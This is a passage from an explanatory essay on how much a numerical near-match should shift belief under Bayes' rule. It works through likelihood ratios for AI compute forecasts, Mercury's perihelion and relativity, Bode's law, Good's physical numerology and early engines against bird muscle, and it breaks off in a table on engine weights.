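# How much a near-match to a reference quantity should shift a prior

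## What a near-match is and how Bayes' rule weighs it

When people cannot measure a quantity, they often reason from one they can measure. An inventor in the 1890s could look at a bird's flight muscles to estimate how strong an engine a flying machine would need. A forecaster can estimate how much computation a human brain performs to judge how much it will take to build an AI system as capable as a person. People then usually argue that the invention must be near because engines have nearly matched muscle, or computers have nearly matched brains. Similarly, astronomers have treated a measured value close to the value a rule gives as support for the rule.

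We can use probability to calculate how far such a near-match should move an opinion, but only after specifying how close the unknown quantity tends to be to the reference when the reference is a good guide, and how widely it might vary if the reference is no guide.

Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* presents the argument as two dialogues, one set in the late 1800s and one about AI. An optimist, Shorty, argues that once engines beat bird muscle in power for their weight, a flying machine should follow within a few years. Shorty expects the same of AI once people can train a brain-sized neural network for the length of a human lifetime. An opponent, Longs, doubts that anyone knows what the key variables are. Kokotajlo defends Shorty against several standard objections, but considers the precedent of flight weak evidence about AI. Kokotajlo adds that it would be strong evidence if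 flight turned out to be typical of machines with an obvious biological counterpart. A probability distribution can make "typical" precise.

### Target, reference, current level and offset

The target quantity is the number we want to know, such as the computation needed to train a human-level AI. The reference quantity is a known or estimated number that someone thinks is informative about the target, such as the computation a brain performs in a lifetime. The current level is how much of the relevant input people can obtain now. The offset is the distance from the reference to the target. Anyone who knew the offset could calculate the target from the reference, so the whole difficulty is in estimating the offset.

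*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates the brain's computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions. FLOP/s is the number performed per second. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s under 10%. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP, which is the usual figure for human-lifetime compute and the reference quantity here.

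Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports New York Times figures that training GPT-1 in 2018 took 18 quintillion calculations (1.8 × 10^19) and training GPT-6 Astra in 2026 took nearly an octillion (10^27). The research group Epoch AI had earlier put the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The current level is therefore almost three orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) above the reference. The offset instead measures how far the compute needed for human-level AI is from the reference. It would be +5 OOMs if human-level AI needed 10^29 FLOP, and −1 if 10^23 FLOP had been enough all along.

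OOMs are the right unit partly because the estimates come from multiplying uncertain factors. Carlsmith's main method starts with the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons). Each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals through synapses per second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Errors in the factors multiply, so their logarithms add. The guess of 10^15 is two OOMs from either end of this range, but on an ordinary scale it would be a hundred times as far from the top as from the bottom. Training compute also grows by multiples, and Epoch AI finds that for frontier language models it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That is 0.7 OOMs a year, so a gap of two OOMs equals about three years of growth anywhere on the scale.

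The offset may not be near zero, and even its sign is uncertain. Carlsmith compares the brain to an old bridge. Counting its bricks might show that 100,000 are enough to build a bridge, but not how few would be enough. Similarly, the least computation that could do a brain's work may be well below the estimate. Training can raise the amount needed, though, because it means running the system many times, as Carlsmith points out. The Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games.

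### Three questions that people run together

A near-match raises three questions: whether the reference is informative about the target, how near the current level is to the reference, and what follows if the current level passes the reference and nothing happens. People who argue from nearness tend to answer only the second but leave the impression that they have answered all three.

Measurement can show that a quantity is near a reference, but only past cases or an understanding of the mechanism can show that the reference is informative. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer already ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, 2.6 OOMs above the 10^15 estimate. Carlsmith still warned that this did not mean human-level AI was coming soon, because creating and training such a system is a substantial further challenge. If the current level has passed a reference without result, that counts against small offsets,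 by an amount that depends on how probable those offsets were beforehand.

Simple arithmetic shows why nearness cannot stand alone. On the logarithmic scale,

distance from current level to target = (reference − current level) + offset

We can measure the bracket, but the offset is unknown. We can't infer anything about the sum from a small bracket until we give the offset a probability distribution, called the reference distribution. People usually base it on a reference class, a set of past cases in which both the reference and the target are known.

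Suppose the current level is two OOMs below the reference, and the target's offset from the reference follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 OOMs. The probability that the target lies within the three OOMs just above the current level is then 66%. If the current level is instead eight OOMs below the reference, the probability falls to about 0.04%, so nearness matters a great deal under this distribution. But if the reference is irrelevant and the target is equally likely to lie anywhere in a 20-OOM range that covers all these values, the probability is 3/20, or 15%, in both cases.

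The nearness of computers to the brain also doesn't help us decide whether the brain is a superb guide to the target or irrelevant to it. How close computers are this year depends on their history, and people who hold one view have no reason to expect a different history from people who hold the other. Evidence that favors one view over the other has to come from cases where somebody knows the target.

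### Bayes' rule in odds form

Call the hypothesis that the reference is informative H1, and the hypothesis that it is irrelevant H0. The odds on H1 are its probability divided by the probability of H0, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The rule for changing one's mind is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before counting the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under H1 than under H0. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. Etz and Wagenmakers (2017), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace the odds form of the rule to a 1921 paper by Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys. When a hypothesis leaves a parameter open, statisticians average the probability of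 the evidence over the parameter's possible values and call the resulting ratio a Bayes factor. Navarro (2023), in *A personal essay on Bayes factors*, describes it as a weight of evidence, the amount by which data should adjust a belief.

Because only the likelihood ratio matters, evidence that is improbable under a hypothesis can still support it. *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* (2018) makes this point about the ordinary significance test, in which a result 1.96 standard errors from the predicted value is conventionally enough to reject the prediction. The test is based on how improbable a result that far away is if the prediction is right. But the same result may be even less probable if the prediction is wrong, depending on the distribution one assumes for that case.

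### A normal distribution against a uniform one

Take a case with a known target, so that the offset x = log10(target/reference) is a measured number. Under H1 the offset follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The mean allows for a reference that is informative but lopsided: if machines of some kind generally need ten times what the animal needs, m is 1. Writing z = (x − m)/s for the number of standard deviations between the observed offset and the centre, the probability density at x is

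1/(s√(2π)) · exp(−z²/2)

Under H0 the reference has nothing to do with the target, which lies anywhere in a range of L OOMs with no part of the range favoured. The density at any point in the range is 1/L. Dividing the density under H1 by the density under H0 gives

likelihood ratio = L/(s√(2π)) · exp(−z²/2)

The distribution under H0 is called a log-uniform prior, and it gives every order of magnitude within a range the same probability. Over the range from 10^20 to 10^40 FLOP, for example, it puts 5% between 10^24 and 10^25 and another 5% between 10^38 and 10^39. A prior that was uniform in FLOP would put 90% of the probability between 10^39 and 10^40, which would be strange for someone who claims not to know the scale of the answer. Some forecasters use a log-uniform prior alone, without favouring any reference quantity.

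With L = 20 and s = 1.5, an offset exactly at the centre (z = 0) gives a likelihood ratio of 20/(1.5 × 2.507), or about 5.3, the largest possible for any offset. It raises prior odds of 0.25 to 1.33, which moves a 20% prior to about 57%. The shift is not larger, even for an exact match within a 20-OOM range, because H1 spreads its probability widely. With s = 1.5, the target under H1 often misses the centre by a factor of 30 in either direction.

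| s (OOMs) | L (OOMs) | Ratio for a match at the centre | A 20% prior becomes | Distance from centre at which the ratio falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20 | 5.3 | 57% | 2.7 OOMs |
| 4 | 20 | 2.0 | 33% | 4.7 OOMs |
| 1.5 | 40 | 10.6 | 73% | 3.3 OOMs |
| 4 | 40 | 4.0 | 50% | 6.7 OOMs |

Although the observed match is perfect in every row, the posterior ranges from 33% to 73%. With a looser reference distribution, an exact match raises the posterior less, but a wider miss can still count in favor. Doubling L doubles the ratio, because a target that could have been anywhere in 40 OOMs was half as likely to land at that spot by luck as one that could have been anywhere in 20. Etz and Wagenmakers quote Jeffreys making the same argument in 1936: if a real difference might have been anywhere within a range m, which corresponds to L here, it is "a remarkable coincidence" that it should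 fall in the stretch near zero.

This dependence on L is uncomfortable, since L describes what one would have believed had the reference been worthless, and few people have thought about that carefully. Berger and Delampady (1987), in *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, show that testing a precise hypothesis against a vague one depends similarly on the spread of the vague hypothesis. They begin with even odds and an observation 1.96 standard errors from the precise value. The precise hypothesis ends with a probability of 0.35 if the spread equals the standard error and 0.60 if it is ten times the standard error, so the same observation can count against the precise hypothesis or for it. The same happens with the near-match formula. With s = 1.5, an offset 1.96 standard deviations from the centre gives a ratio of 0.8 if L is 20 and 1.6 if L is 40.

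No value of L is neutral, so one cannot avoid the choice by making the vague hypothesis as vague as possible. Berger and Delampady call that move "ridiculous", because an infinitely wide alternative makes the precise hypothesis certain whatever the data. In the formula, the ratio goes to infinity at every offset as L does, so even a miss by nine OOMs would confirm the reference. The most defensible L is probably the range of answers that an informed person who had never heard of the reference would have taken seriously, written down before anyone looks at the match.

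The value of s deserves the same caution. Someone unsure of s can average the results for several values. With equal weight on s = 1.5 and s = 4, and L = 20, a match at the centre gives (5.3 + 2.0)/2, or about 3.7, and this average is a Bayes factor in the strict sense. Someone who wants the reference to look good may instead choose s after seeing the offset. The formula is largest when s equals the distance between the offset and the centre, where it gives L divided by 4.13 times that distance. For L = 20, an offset one OOM from the centre can yield at most 4.8, and an offset three OOMs away at most 1.6. These ceilings are useful in an argument because they hold whatever s an opponent picks. Berger and Delampady use the same method on the other side of the comparison, bounding the Bayes factor over whole families of vague hypotheses so that they don't have to defend a particular one.

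Often the evidence is only a statement that the target was "within an order of magnitude" of the reference. The calculation then uses the probability of an interval instead of the density at a point. With m = 0, s = 1.5 and L = 20, the chance that the offset lies between −1 and +1 is about 0.50 under H1 and 2/20, or 0.10, under H0. The ratio is about 5, which raises a 20% prior to about 55%. This is slightly below the ratio of 5.3 for an exact hit because the interval covers everything from a perfect match to a miss by a factor of ten, for which the exact formula gives 4.3.

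Reporting a wider interval loses more information. "Within three OOMs" has a probability of 0.95 under H1 and 0.30 under H0, a ratio of 3.2. But if the actual offset was 2.9, the exact formula gives 0.8, which is slight evidence against the reference. Someone who knows the exact figure and reports only the interval therefore makes evidence against the reference look like evidence for it, without saying anything false.

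### The mixture prior

Few people are sure that a reference is informative or sure that it is worthless. A mixture prior puts weight w on H1 and 1 − w on H0, and makes the density at any offset the weighted sum of the two:

w × (normal density) + (1 − w) × (1/L)

Etz and Wagenmakers credit the biologist J. B. S. Haldane with an early, fully worked example from 1932. Haldane wanted to know how often two genes of the plant *Primula sinensis* separate in the offspring. Genes on different chromosomes separate half the time. Genes on the same chromosome separate at some rate between zero and a half, and Haldane treated every rate in that range as equally probable. The plant has twelve pairs of chromosomes, so two random genes have an 11/12 chance of lying on different ones. Haldane therefore put a lump of probability, 11/12, on a rate of exactly 0.5 and spread the remaining 1/12 evenly below it.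 In the example, a family of 400 seedlings shows 160 separations. That result is about 390 times as probable under the spread-out part as under the lump, which overturns the prior odds of 11 to 1 in favor of the lump and reduces its probability to 0.028. Haldane's final estimate of the rate, 0.4028, still averages over both parts.

For a near-match, a bell curve around the reference replaces Haldane's lump on a single value, because nobody expects a machine to need exactly what an animal needs. Berger and Delampady observe that most "precise" hypotheses are also approximate. For example, when people say that vitamin C has no effect on colds, they mean that any effect is very small.

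A match at the centre, with s = 1.5 and L = 20, raises w from 0.2 to 0.57 by the odds rule. This update requires a known target. If the target is unknown, there is no offset to put into the formula, and the mixture serves as a forecast. In the earlier example, the current level is two OOMs below the reference and the question is whether the target lies in the next three OOMs. At w = 0.2 the probability is 0.2 × 66% + 0.8 × 15%, or 25%. At w = 0.57 it is 44%. A past match can therefore raise a forecast about something not yet built, but only if the past and present cases belong to the same reference class, so that w carries over from one to the other.

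The mixture also guards against overconfidence far from the reference. Navarro suspects that even modest mistakes in a prior, especially in its tails, can affect a Bayes factor in strange ways, and a normal distribution has very thin tails. With s = 1.5, the density at an offset of five OOMs is 0.001 per OOM under a normal distribution alone. Under the mixture with w = 0.57, it is 0.022, more than twenty times as much, and nearly all of that comes from the component in which the reference is uninformative.

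## Mercury's orbit and Bode's law: two numerical matches in astronomy

Astronomers have measured how fast Mercury's orbit turns and how far each planet lies from the Sun. Because these values are known, anyone can look for a near-match without making a forecast. The reference quantity for Mercury came from a theory with nothing to adjust, while those for the planets' distances came from a formula that someone found by trying out number sequences. Both the theory and the formula come within a few percent of most of the measured values, but their matches provide very different amounts of evidence.

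### Mercury's perihelion

Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, advances by 5,599 arcseconds per century as seen from Earth (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, attribute about 5,025 of these arcseconds to the slow change in the direction of Earth's axis and 531 to the pull of the other planets. That leaves about 43 arcseconds that Newton's law of gravitation did not explain.

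The French astronomer Urbain Leverrier had drawn attention to the problem in the 1840s. He had also helped predict Neptune from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, so it seemed reasonable to guess that another unseen planet, named Vulcan, lay inside Mercury's orbit. Other astronomers proposed rings of matter around the Sun, a slightly flattened Sun, or an exponent in Newton's law that was not quite 2. Each proposal contained a quantity that its supporters could adjust to fit Mercury's motion. Jefferys and Berger call such a theory "fudged Newtonian". Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in 1915, predicted a single figure, with no way to adjust it.

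Jefferys and Berger use a measurement by the astronomer Charles Lane Poor, an opponent of relativity. In 1921 Poor gave the unexplained advance as 41.6 ± 1.4 arcseconds per century and the relativistic prediction as 42.9. Jefferys and Berger take the 1.4 to be a "probable error", an older convention equal to 0.6745 standard deviations, so they use a standard deviation of 2.0. The measurement is then 0.65 standard deviations below the prediction. The offset is only −0.013 orders of magnitude, but measurement error is the more useful unit here because the theory predicts a single value.

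If relativity is right, the probability density at the measured value is

1/(2.0 × 2.507) × exp(−0.65²/2) = 0.16

A perfect hit would have given 0.20. The fudged theory is harder to score, because someone has to decide how large an anomaly it would have led people to expect before they looked at Mercury. Jefferys and Berger use a normal distribution centered on zero, since Newton's law was well established and small departures from it were more believable than large ones. They set its standard deviation at 50, because anything that moved Mercury's perihelion by 100 arcseconds per century would also have disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice. Measurement error widens the 50 very slightly, to √(50² + 2²) = 50.04, and the density is

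1/(50.04 × 2.507) × exp(−0.831²/2) = 0.0056

Dividing the unrounded densities gives a likelihood ratio of 28.6 in favor of relativity. This raises a prior probability of 50% to 97%. It would raise a prior of 10% to 76%, according to *Ockham's Razor* (2012), a blog post on the same calculation.

Both theories are consistent with the measurement, which is less than one standard deviation from the center of either distribution. The fudged theory's distribution is 25 times as wide, which accounts for a factor of 25 in the ratio of 28.6. Relativity's slightly closer fit accounts for the remaining factor of 1.14. Because width matters so much, the ratio also depends on how precisely astronomers could measure the anomaly. With a standard deviation of 20 instead of 2.0, the same two numbers would give a ratio of only 3.6.

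### Changing the alternative

Jefferys and Berger admit that the choice of 50 looks arbitrary. Repeating the calculation with other values shows how much depends on it:

| Spread assumed for the fudged theory (arcseconds per century) | Likelihood ratio for relativity |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17,000 |
| 20 | 69 |
| 42 | 27.8 |
| 50 | 28.6 |
| 100 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 405 |

The fudged theory does badly at a spread of 10 because the measurement lies four standard deviations out in its tail, and at 1,000 because most of its probability is on anomalies far from the observed one. Beyond a spread of about 100, doubling the spread roughly doubles the ratio, just as doubling L does in the near-match formula. A vague enough alternative would therefore again make the match look impressive.

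Jefferys and Berger address this by using the spread least favorable to relativity. The ratio has a minimum of 27.76, at a spread of about 42, so the evidence for relativity is at least that strong for any normal distribution centered on zero. If the distribution need not be normal, but only symmetric about zero and decreasing on both sides, the ratio is still at least 15. The distribution that comes closest to this limit is flat and extends about 46 arcseconds on either side of zero, slightly past the measurement.

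That bound depends partly on symmetry. If a theory could only push the perihelion forward, a flat distribution from 0 to 46 would reduce the ratio to about 7.5. With no restrictions on the alternative, the evidence for relativity disappears. A Newtonian who looked up the measurement and then set the fudge at 41.6 would get a density of 0.20 against relativity's 0.16, a ratio of 0.81. The bound is useful only because it excludes alternatives chosen after seeing the measurement.

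Further evidence about the alternative can change the ratio far more than a closer match would. *Evidence and Elimination* (Costa, 2025) compares relativity with the Vulcan hypothesis and gets a ratio of about 400, using an anomaly of 43 ± 0.5 arcseconds and an initial spread of 20. Costa then treats the decades of failed searches for Vulcan as a second observation, with a value of zero and a standard deviation of 5. This narrows the spread to 4.85 and raises the ratio to about 6 × 10^17. The failed searches surely counted heavily against the Vulcan hypothesis, but the number deserves little trust because it depends on the tail of a normal curve, almost nine standard deviations from the center.

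### The rule for planetary distances

Bode's law, also called the Titius-Bode law, gives the distances of the planets from the Sun in astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the Earth's distance. Mercury is at 0.4. Each later distance is 0.4 plus a number that starts at 0.3 for Venus and doubles at every step:

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^n, with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on

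Mercury fits Bode's law only if n is minus infinity. Hayes and Tremaine (1997), in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, note that nothing justifies this except the better fit. Continuing the sequence to n = −1 would put Mercury at 0.55 AU, about 40% too far out.

*Mendeléeff, Bode, and precognition*, a short essay on numerical laws, has a table of the distances predicted by Bode's law and the actual distances. The last column gives the offset of each actual distance from the predicted one.

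| Body | Rule (AU) | Actual (AU) | Offset (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | +0.01 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | −0.02 |
| Asteroid belt | 2.8 | 2.77 | −0.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0.00 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.54 | −0.02 |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.18 | −0.01 |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.06 | −0.11 |
| Pluto | 77.2 | 39.79 | −0.29 |

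The essay discounts Mercury, Venus and the Earth because they fix the formula's constants, but it seems too generous in treating Jupiter as an impressive extrapolation. According to the magazine Astronomy (2006), Johann Daniel Titius found the progression in 1766 by playing with number sequences until one worked, and Johann Elert Bode published it in 1772. Astronomers already knew the distances of Jupiter and Saturn by then, and a sequence that missed them would not have counted as working.

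Uranus and the asteroids are better tests of the rule because nobody had found them when it was proposed. William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, close to the distance that the rule gives for the next planet after Saturn. The rule also gives a distance between Mars and Jupiter, where astronomers knew of no planet. Whewell, a nineteenth-century historian of science, described how German astronomers formed associations to look for the missing planet. The first asteroid was discovered in that gap soon afterwards.

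We can score these discoveries with the formula for a normal distribution against a uniform one. The rule's typical miss for the six planets known to Titius is 0.014 OOMs, so a fair allowance for the next planet might be a standard deviation of 0.02. If Uranus could otherwise have been anywhere from 10 to 100 AU, a range of one OOM, its position favors the rule by a factor of 18. The asteroid belt, which could have been anywhere between Mars and Jupiter, adds a factor of 10. Neptune, again with a range of one OOM, counts against the rule by a factor of about 230,000. With a standard deviation of 0.05, Neptune would count only slightly against the rule, but Pluto would count heavily against it. Hayes and Tremaine doubt that the asteroid belt should count at all, since its total mass is far smaller than any planet's.

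### Good's factor and Efron's reply

The rule is therefore false as a law covering every planet. In 1969 the statistician I. J. Good tested whether its fit to the remaining planets could be an accident, in an analysis that Hayes and Tremaine summarize. His null model, the hypothesis of no pattern, placed the planets at random with a log-uniform distribution. He included the asteroid belt but left out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto, and divided the likelihood ratio by 5 as a penalty for these omissions. The resulting ratio favored a real pattern by a factor of 300 to 700.

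Bradley Efron, another statistician, replied in 1971 that fitting such a curve to ten points with three exceptions "brings one to the far edge of the known world", but he objected mainly to the null model. From Venus outwards, the gaps between neighboring planets grow steadily, except for the last, between Neptune and Pluto. Efron proposed a null model in which the distances are random but the gaps always increase. Good's method then gave odds of only 8 to 5 for Bode's law, and Efron concluded that there was no compelling evidence against an accident. In 1988 Bruce Conway and Richard Zelenka repeated the analysis, leaving out only Pluto, and got a ratio of about 1.

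The drop from several hundred to 1.6 probably comes mostly from a difference in null models rather than a deep disagreement about the evidence. When Hayes and Tremaine placed nine planets log-uniformly at random between 0.2 and 50 AU, the gaps increased steadily with distance from the Sun in only 0.4% of cases. Suppose that Efron's null model is Good's restricted to those cases. Any system with increasing gaps is then 250 times as probable under Efron's model as under Good's, because the same total probability is spread over 1/250 of the possibilities. Multiplying Efron's 1.6 by 250 gives 400, which is inside Good's range. This comparison is rough, since Good scored seven bodies and a shorter series has increasing gaps more often. Still, it suggests that most of Good's factor was evidence for increasing gaps, which Efron assumed at the outset.

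Efron was entitled to assume them only if something other than Bode's law would produce them. Hayes and Tremaine say that his only reason was that Bode's law predicts them, and object that the assumption has no physical basis. Good's null model also has a physical problem, because it allows two planets to have almost the same orbit, and such a pair would not last.

Good answers this sort of criticism in a later chapter, *A Quantal Hypothesis for Hadrons and the Judging of Physical Numerology*, complaining that statisticians are too ready to discard a hypothesis once they have shown that it is not exactly true. Good would rather "smudge" it by replacing the exact claim with an approximate one, and names Bode's law as a hypothesis that is probably wrong but "might be suggestive of something better". This is a fair defense of taking the pattern seriously, but it does not settle which null model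 to use, and the size of the factor depends on that choice.

### The price of having many formulas to choose from

Good's chapter uses the term "physical numerology" for unexplained formulas that connect measured numbers. Good does not mean the term as an insult, and counts Kepler's third law among the successes. Good asks whether such a formula agreed with the measurements when it was published, whether it agrees with the latest ones, and whether its accuracy has improved or worsened since publication. The accuracy of Bode's law, for example, improved with the discovery of Uranus but became much worse with that of Neptune. Good also asks how many digits of the formula's result are correct, how simple the formula is, how probable it was beforehand, and whether it belongs to a family of similar formulas that also work.

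Simplicity matters because there are so many complicated formulas that some are bound to fit. Good defines a formula's complexity as −log10 of its prior probability, so a formula with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 has a complexity of 3. The formula's score is the number of correct digits minus its complexity.

Good's best example is Lenz's 1951 observation that the mass of the proton divided by the mass of the electron is close to 6π^5, which equals 1836.118. The measured value in Good's chapter is 1836.1527, so the formula is correct to about one part in 50,000, or 4.7 digits.

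To find the complexity, Good ranks numbers and operations by how readily they come up in physics, relying mostly on judgment but also on counts from two physics articles. An item of rank r gets the probability 2/((r + 1)(r + 2)). The number 6 has rank 6 and probability 1/28, π has rank 9 and probability 1/55, raising to a power has rank 7 and probability 1/36, and 5 has rank 13 and probability 1/105. The product of these probabilities is about 1 in 5.8 million.

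Good then divides by 2 for each of the three numbers, because each could have appeared as its reciprocal, and multiplies by 2 because Lenz could have written the factors in either order. Good also multiplies by 3,672, since nobody would have considered a formula whose value was not roughly the right size. The result is about 1 in 6,300, a complexity of 3.8. The score is therefore 4.7 − 3.8 = 0.9, or odds of about 8 to 1 that the formula has some good explanation. Good regards such odds as only suggestive, because so many of the inputs are personal judgments.

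| Formula for the proton-electron mass ratio | Value | Correct digits | Complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenz: 6π^5 | 1836.118 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Sirag: 136 × 135/10 | 1836 | 4.1 | 4.4 | −0.3 |
| Worrall: 10^4/(2e) | 1839.39 | 2.8 | 4.1 | −1.3 |
| Good: 137²/(10 × 46/45) | 1836.10 | 4.5 | 8.9 | −4.4 |
| Parker-Rhodes: a long expression in 137, π and fractions | 1836.1515 | 6.2 | 11.0 | −4.8 |

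Parker-Rhodes's expression is the most accurate formula, correct to better than one part in a million, but it has the worst score because there are so many expressions of that length that a match this close is unremarkable. Good's own formula from 1960 scores almost as badly.

Smaller choices also lower the prior. In another part of the chapter, Good examines a formula for the difference between the masses of the neutron and the proton, divided by the mass of the proton. Dividing by the neutron's mass, or by the average of the two, would have been about as natural, so Good lowers the prior by a factor of roughly 3 to account for picking the version that fits. After this and several other reductions, Good puts the prior probability of the preferred version between 1 in 36,000 and 1 in 1,800. The match favors the formula by a factor of 83,000, but with so low a prior, the posterior odds are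 only between 2 and 46 to 1.

Mercury's anomaly incurs no such charge, because Einstein derived the number from a theory and did not pick it from a list. For a formula with no complexity to pay for, Good has a rule of thumb: the likelihood ratio is 10 to the power of

correct digits − 0.217 × (z² − 1)

where z is the distance between prediction and measurement in standard errors. Poor's figures give 1.1 correct digits, after allowing for the measurement error, and z is 0.65. The ratio is then 10^1.23, or about 17, close to the range that Jefferys and Berger reached by a different route.

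Bode's law should be penalized for its exceptions, and Good's factor of 5 may be too small. There are 120 ways to leave out three of the ten bodies in the table. If a supporter of the law would have accepted any of them, the penalty should be about 120, which would cut Good's 300 to 700 to between 13 and 29. But Good left out one body at the inner end of the series and two at the outer end, and there are only four ways to remove three bodies from the ends. A penalty of 5 is about right for someone who had decided in advance that the law could fail only at the extremes, but nobody seems to have decided that before Neptune was found at a distance that didn't fit the law.

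### A real pattern with the wrong explanation

Hayes and Tremaine tried to build a null model with some physics in it. They generated random systems of nine planets and discarded any in which two neighbors were too close together for their orbits to remain stable. They used several definitions of "too close" and kept 4,096 systems for each. They fitted every system with a generalized Bode's law, a + b × c^i, where i numbers the planets and a, b and c are free parameters. They also allowed the same kinds of exceptions that astronomers had made for our solar system: one gap, like the one between Mars and Jupiter, and up to three ignored planets. They therefore tried 260 fits for each system.

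With no gap allowed, between about 15% and 70% of the random systems fitted better than the real one, depending on the stability rule and the number of ignored planets. With a gap, the solar system did better, but in every case about 4% or more of the random systems still beat it. Hayes and Tremaine converted these percentages into likelihood ratios using a formula from Efron, and none was much above 5. When they counted the asteroid belt as a planet and allowed no exceptions, the ratios ranged from about 1 to 8.

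The random systems fit so well because tightly packed planets are spaced by a constant ratio if each keeps others out of a zone whose width is proportional to its distance from the Sun. When the zone extends inwards and outwards by a third of the planet's distance, each planet is (1 + 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 2 times as far out as the last, close to the doubling in Bode's law. Looser packing makes the ratios less regular. Lecar had already suggested in *Bode's Law* in the 1970s that random distances would produce roughly constant ratios if neighboring planets could not be too close.

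On this account the regular spacing of the planets is not an accident, but it doesn't support the particular numbers 0.4 and 0.3 or any special law behind them. Good's factor cannot distinguish this account from a special law, because it compares Bode's law with planets scattered without constraint. Any explanation that predicts roughly constant ratios would also do well in that comparison, so the evidence against an accident is shared among all such explanations, including those nobody has thought of.

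Good gives a similar example from chemistry. In 1815 William Prout proposed that all atomic weights are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's, and inferred that all the elements are made of hydrogen. In a table of 49 atomic weights from 1960, 27 are within 0.1 of a whole number, compared with about 10 expected by chance. That excess is six standard deviations, which rules out an accident, but many of the other weights are far from whole numbers, so Prout's law is false. Good calls a formula "correct" if a good explanation for it exists, even an undiscovered one, and "partly correct" if some theory would explain why it is a good approximation. Prout's law is partly correct because atomic nuclei consist of protons and neutrons, which have nearly the same mass.

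Bode's law may be partly correct in the same way, which can be tested on other planetary systems. In Centauri Dreams' *Can We Find Exoplanets Using the Titius-Bode Relation?*, Steffen Kjær Jacobsen describes applying a modified rule to 151 systems in which the Kepler space telescope had found three to six planets. In 124 of them, the rule fitted at least as well as it does in our system. *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius–Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* (Krommydas and Scardigli, 2025) also reports evidence for a generalized rule in 32 planetary systems. These results make a coincidence peculiar to our system less likely, but a generalized rule is easy to satisfy. If even two of its constants can vary between systems, fitting them to a three-planet system leaves only one distance to test the rule on.

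Other kinds of short series also fit such rules. *Mendeléeff, Bode, and precognition* describes an informal trial, done with the statistician Jim Zidek, that fitted Bode's formula to short sequences with both constants free. Several sequences gave an excellent fit. The early prime numbers did not, and the gestation periods of ten mammals did so only after the experimenters left out the whale and the elephant.

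Neptune's orbit refutes Bode's law as a formula, but a false formula can still describe a pattern that has a cause. The magazine *Astronomy* is therefore wrong to conclude that the law is "just a coincidence" because Neptune doesn't fit it. The magazine adds that the planetary science journal *Icarus* no longer accepts papers claiming to explain the law, which is an understandable policy.

Relativity's factor of 28.6 has the same limitation. It favors Einstein's theory over the fudged Newtonian one, but it would equally favor any other theory that predicted 42.9 without adjustment. Physicists needed predictions on which such theories differed to tell them apart. General relativity also predicted that gravity bends light and slows clocks, and physicists could test both.

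## Engine power and bird muscle: the case of powered flight

Unlike Titius, who fitted a formula to planets whose distances were already known, people who wanted to fly had a reference long before they had a target. Throughout the nineteenth century they could compare engines with bird muscle, but nobody could be sure how light an engine had to be until a machine flew. In 2021, Kokotajlo argued that the comparison would have given the right answer, because powered flight arrived at about the time engines reached the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle.

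The reference quantity is the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, the target is the ratio a flying machine's engine needs, and the current level is the ratio of the best engine available.

### The engines and the muscles

Kokotajlo started with a hunch that power-to-weight ratio was the variable that mattered. Halfway through a first draft, he looked up the engine of the Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. A research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for engines from the whole period, concentrating on those built before 1910. On the graph of these figures, the ratio improves over time, and powered flight arrives at about the point where engines match bird muscle.

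Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines, though Kokotajlo expects that historical accounts would have mentioned any engine far ahead of its rivals. For most of the steam engines, Nanjajjar could find only the weight of the whole locomotive. Kokotajlo guesses that the engine made up about half of that weight, which would double the power-to-weight ratio, but the two best steam engines needed no such correction. The figure for birds comes from a single species. Doubling or halving any of these numbers changes it by 0.3 OOMs, which hardly matters on a graph of a century's engines. It matters more for dating when engines matched bird muscle, because they were already within an OOM of it by 1890.

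The concluding chapter of *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894), the engineer Octave Chanute's review of other people's attempts at flight, gives the weights of engines and muscles per horsepower. A lower weight per horsepower is better. According to Air Facts Journal, the Wrights calculated that their machine would fly with an engine of 8 or 9 horsepower weighing 180 pounds, which is 20 to 22.5 pounds per horsepower.

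| Source of power | Pounds per horsepower | Power-to-weight compared with muscle in ordinary flight (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest electric motors in use, 1890 | 130 | −0.81 |
| Lightest gas engines in use, 1890 | 88 | −0.64 |
| Lightest steam engines in use, 1890 | 60 | −0.48 |
| The Wrights' requirement | 20 to 22.5 | −0.05 to 0 |
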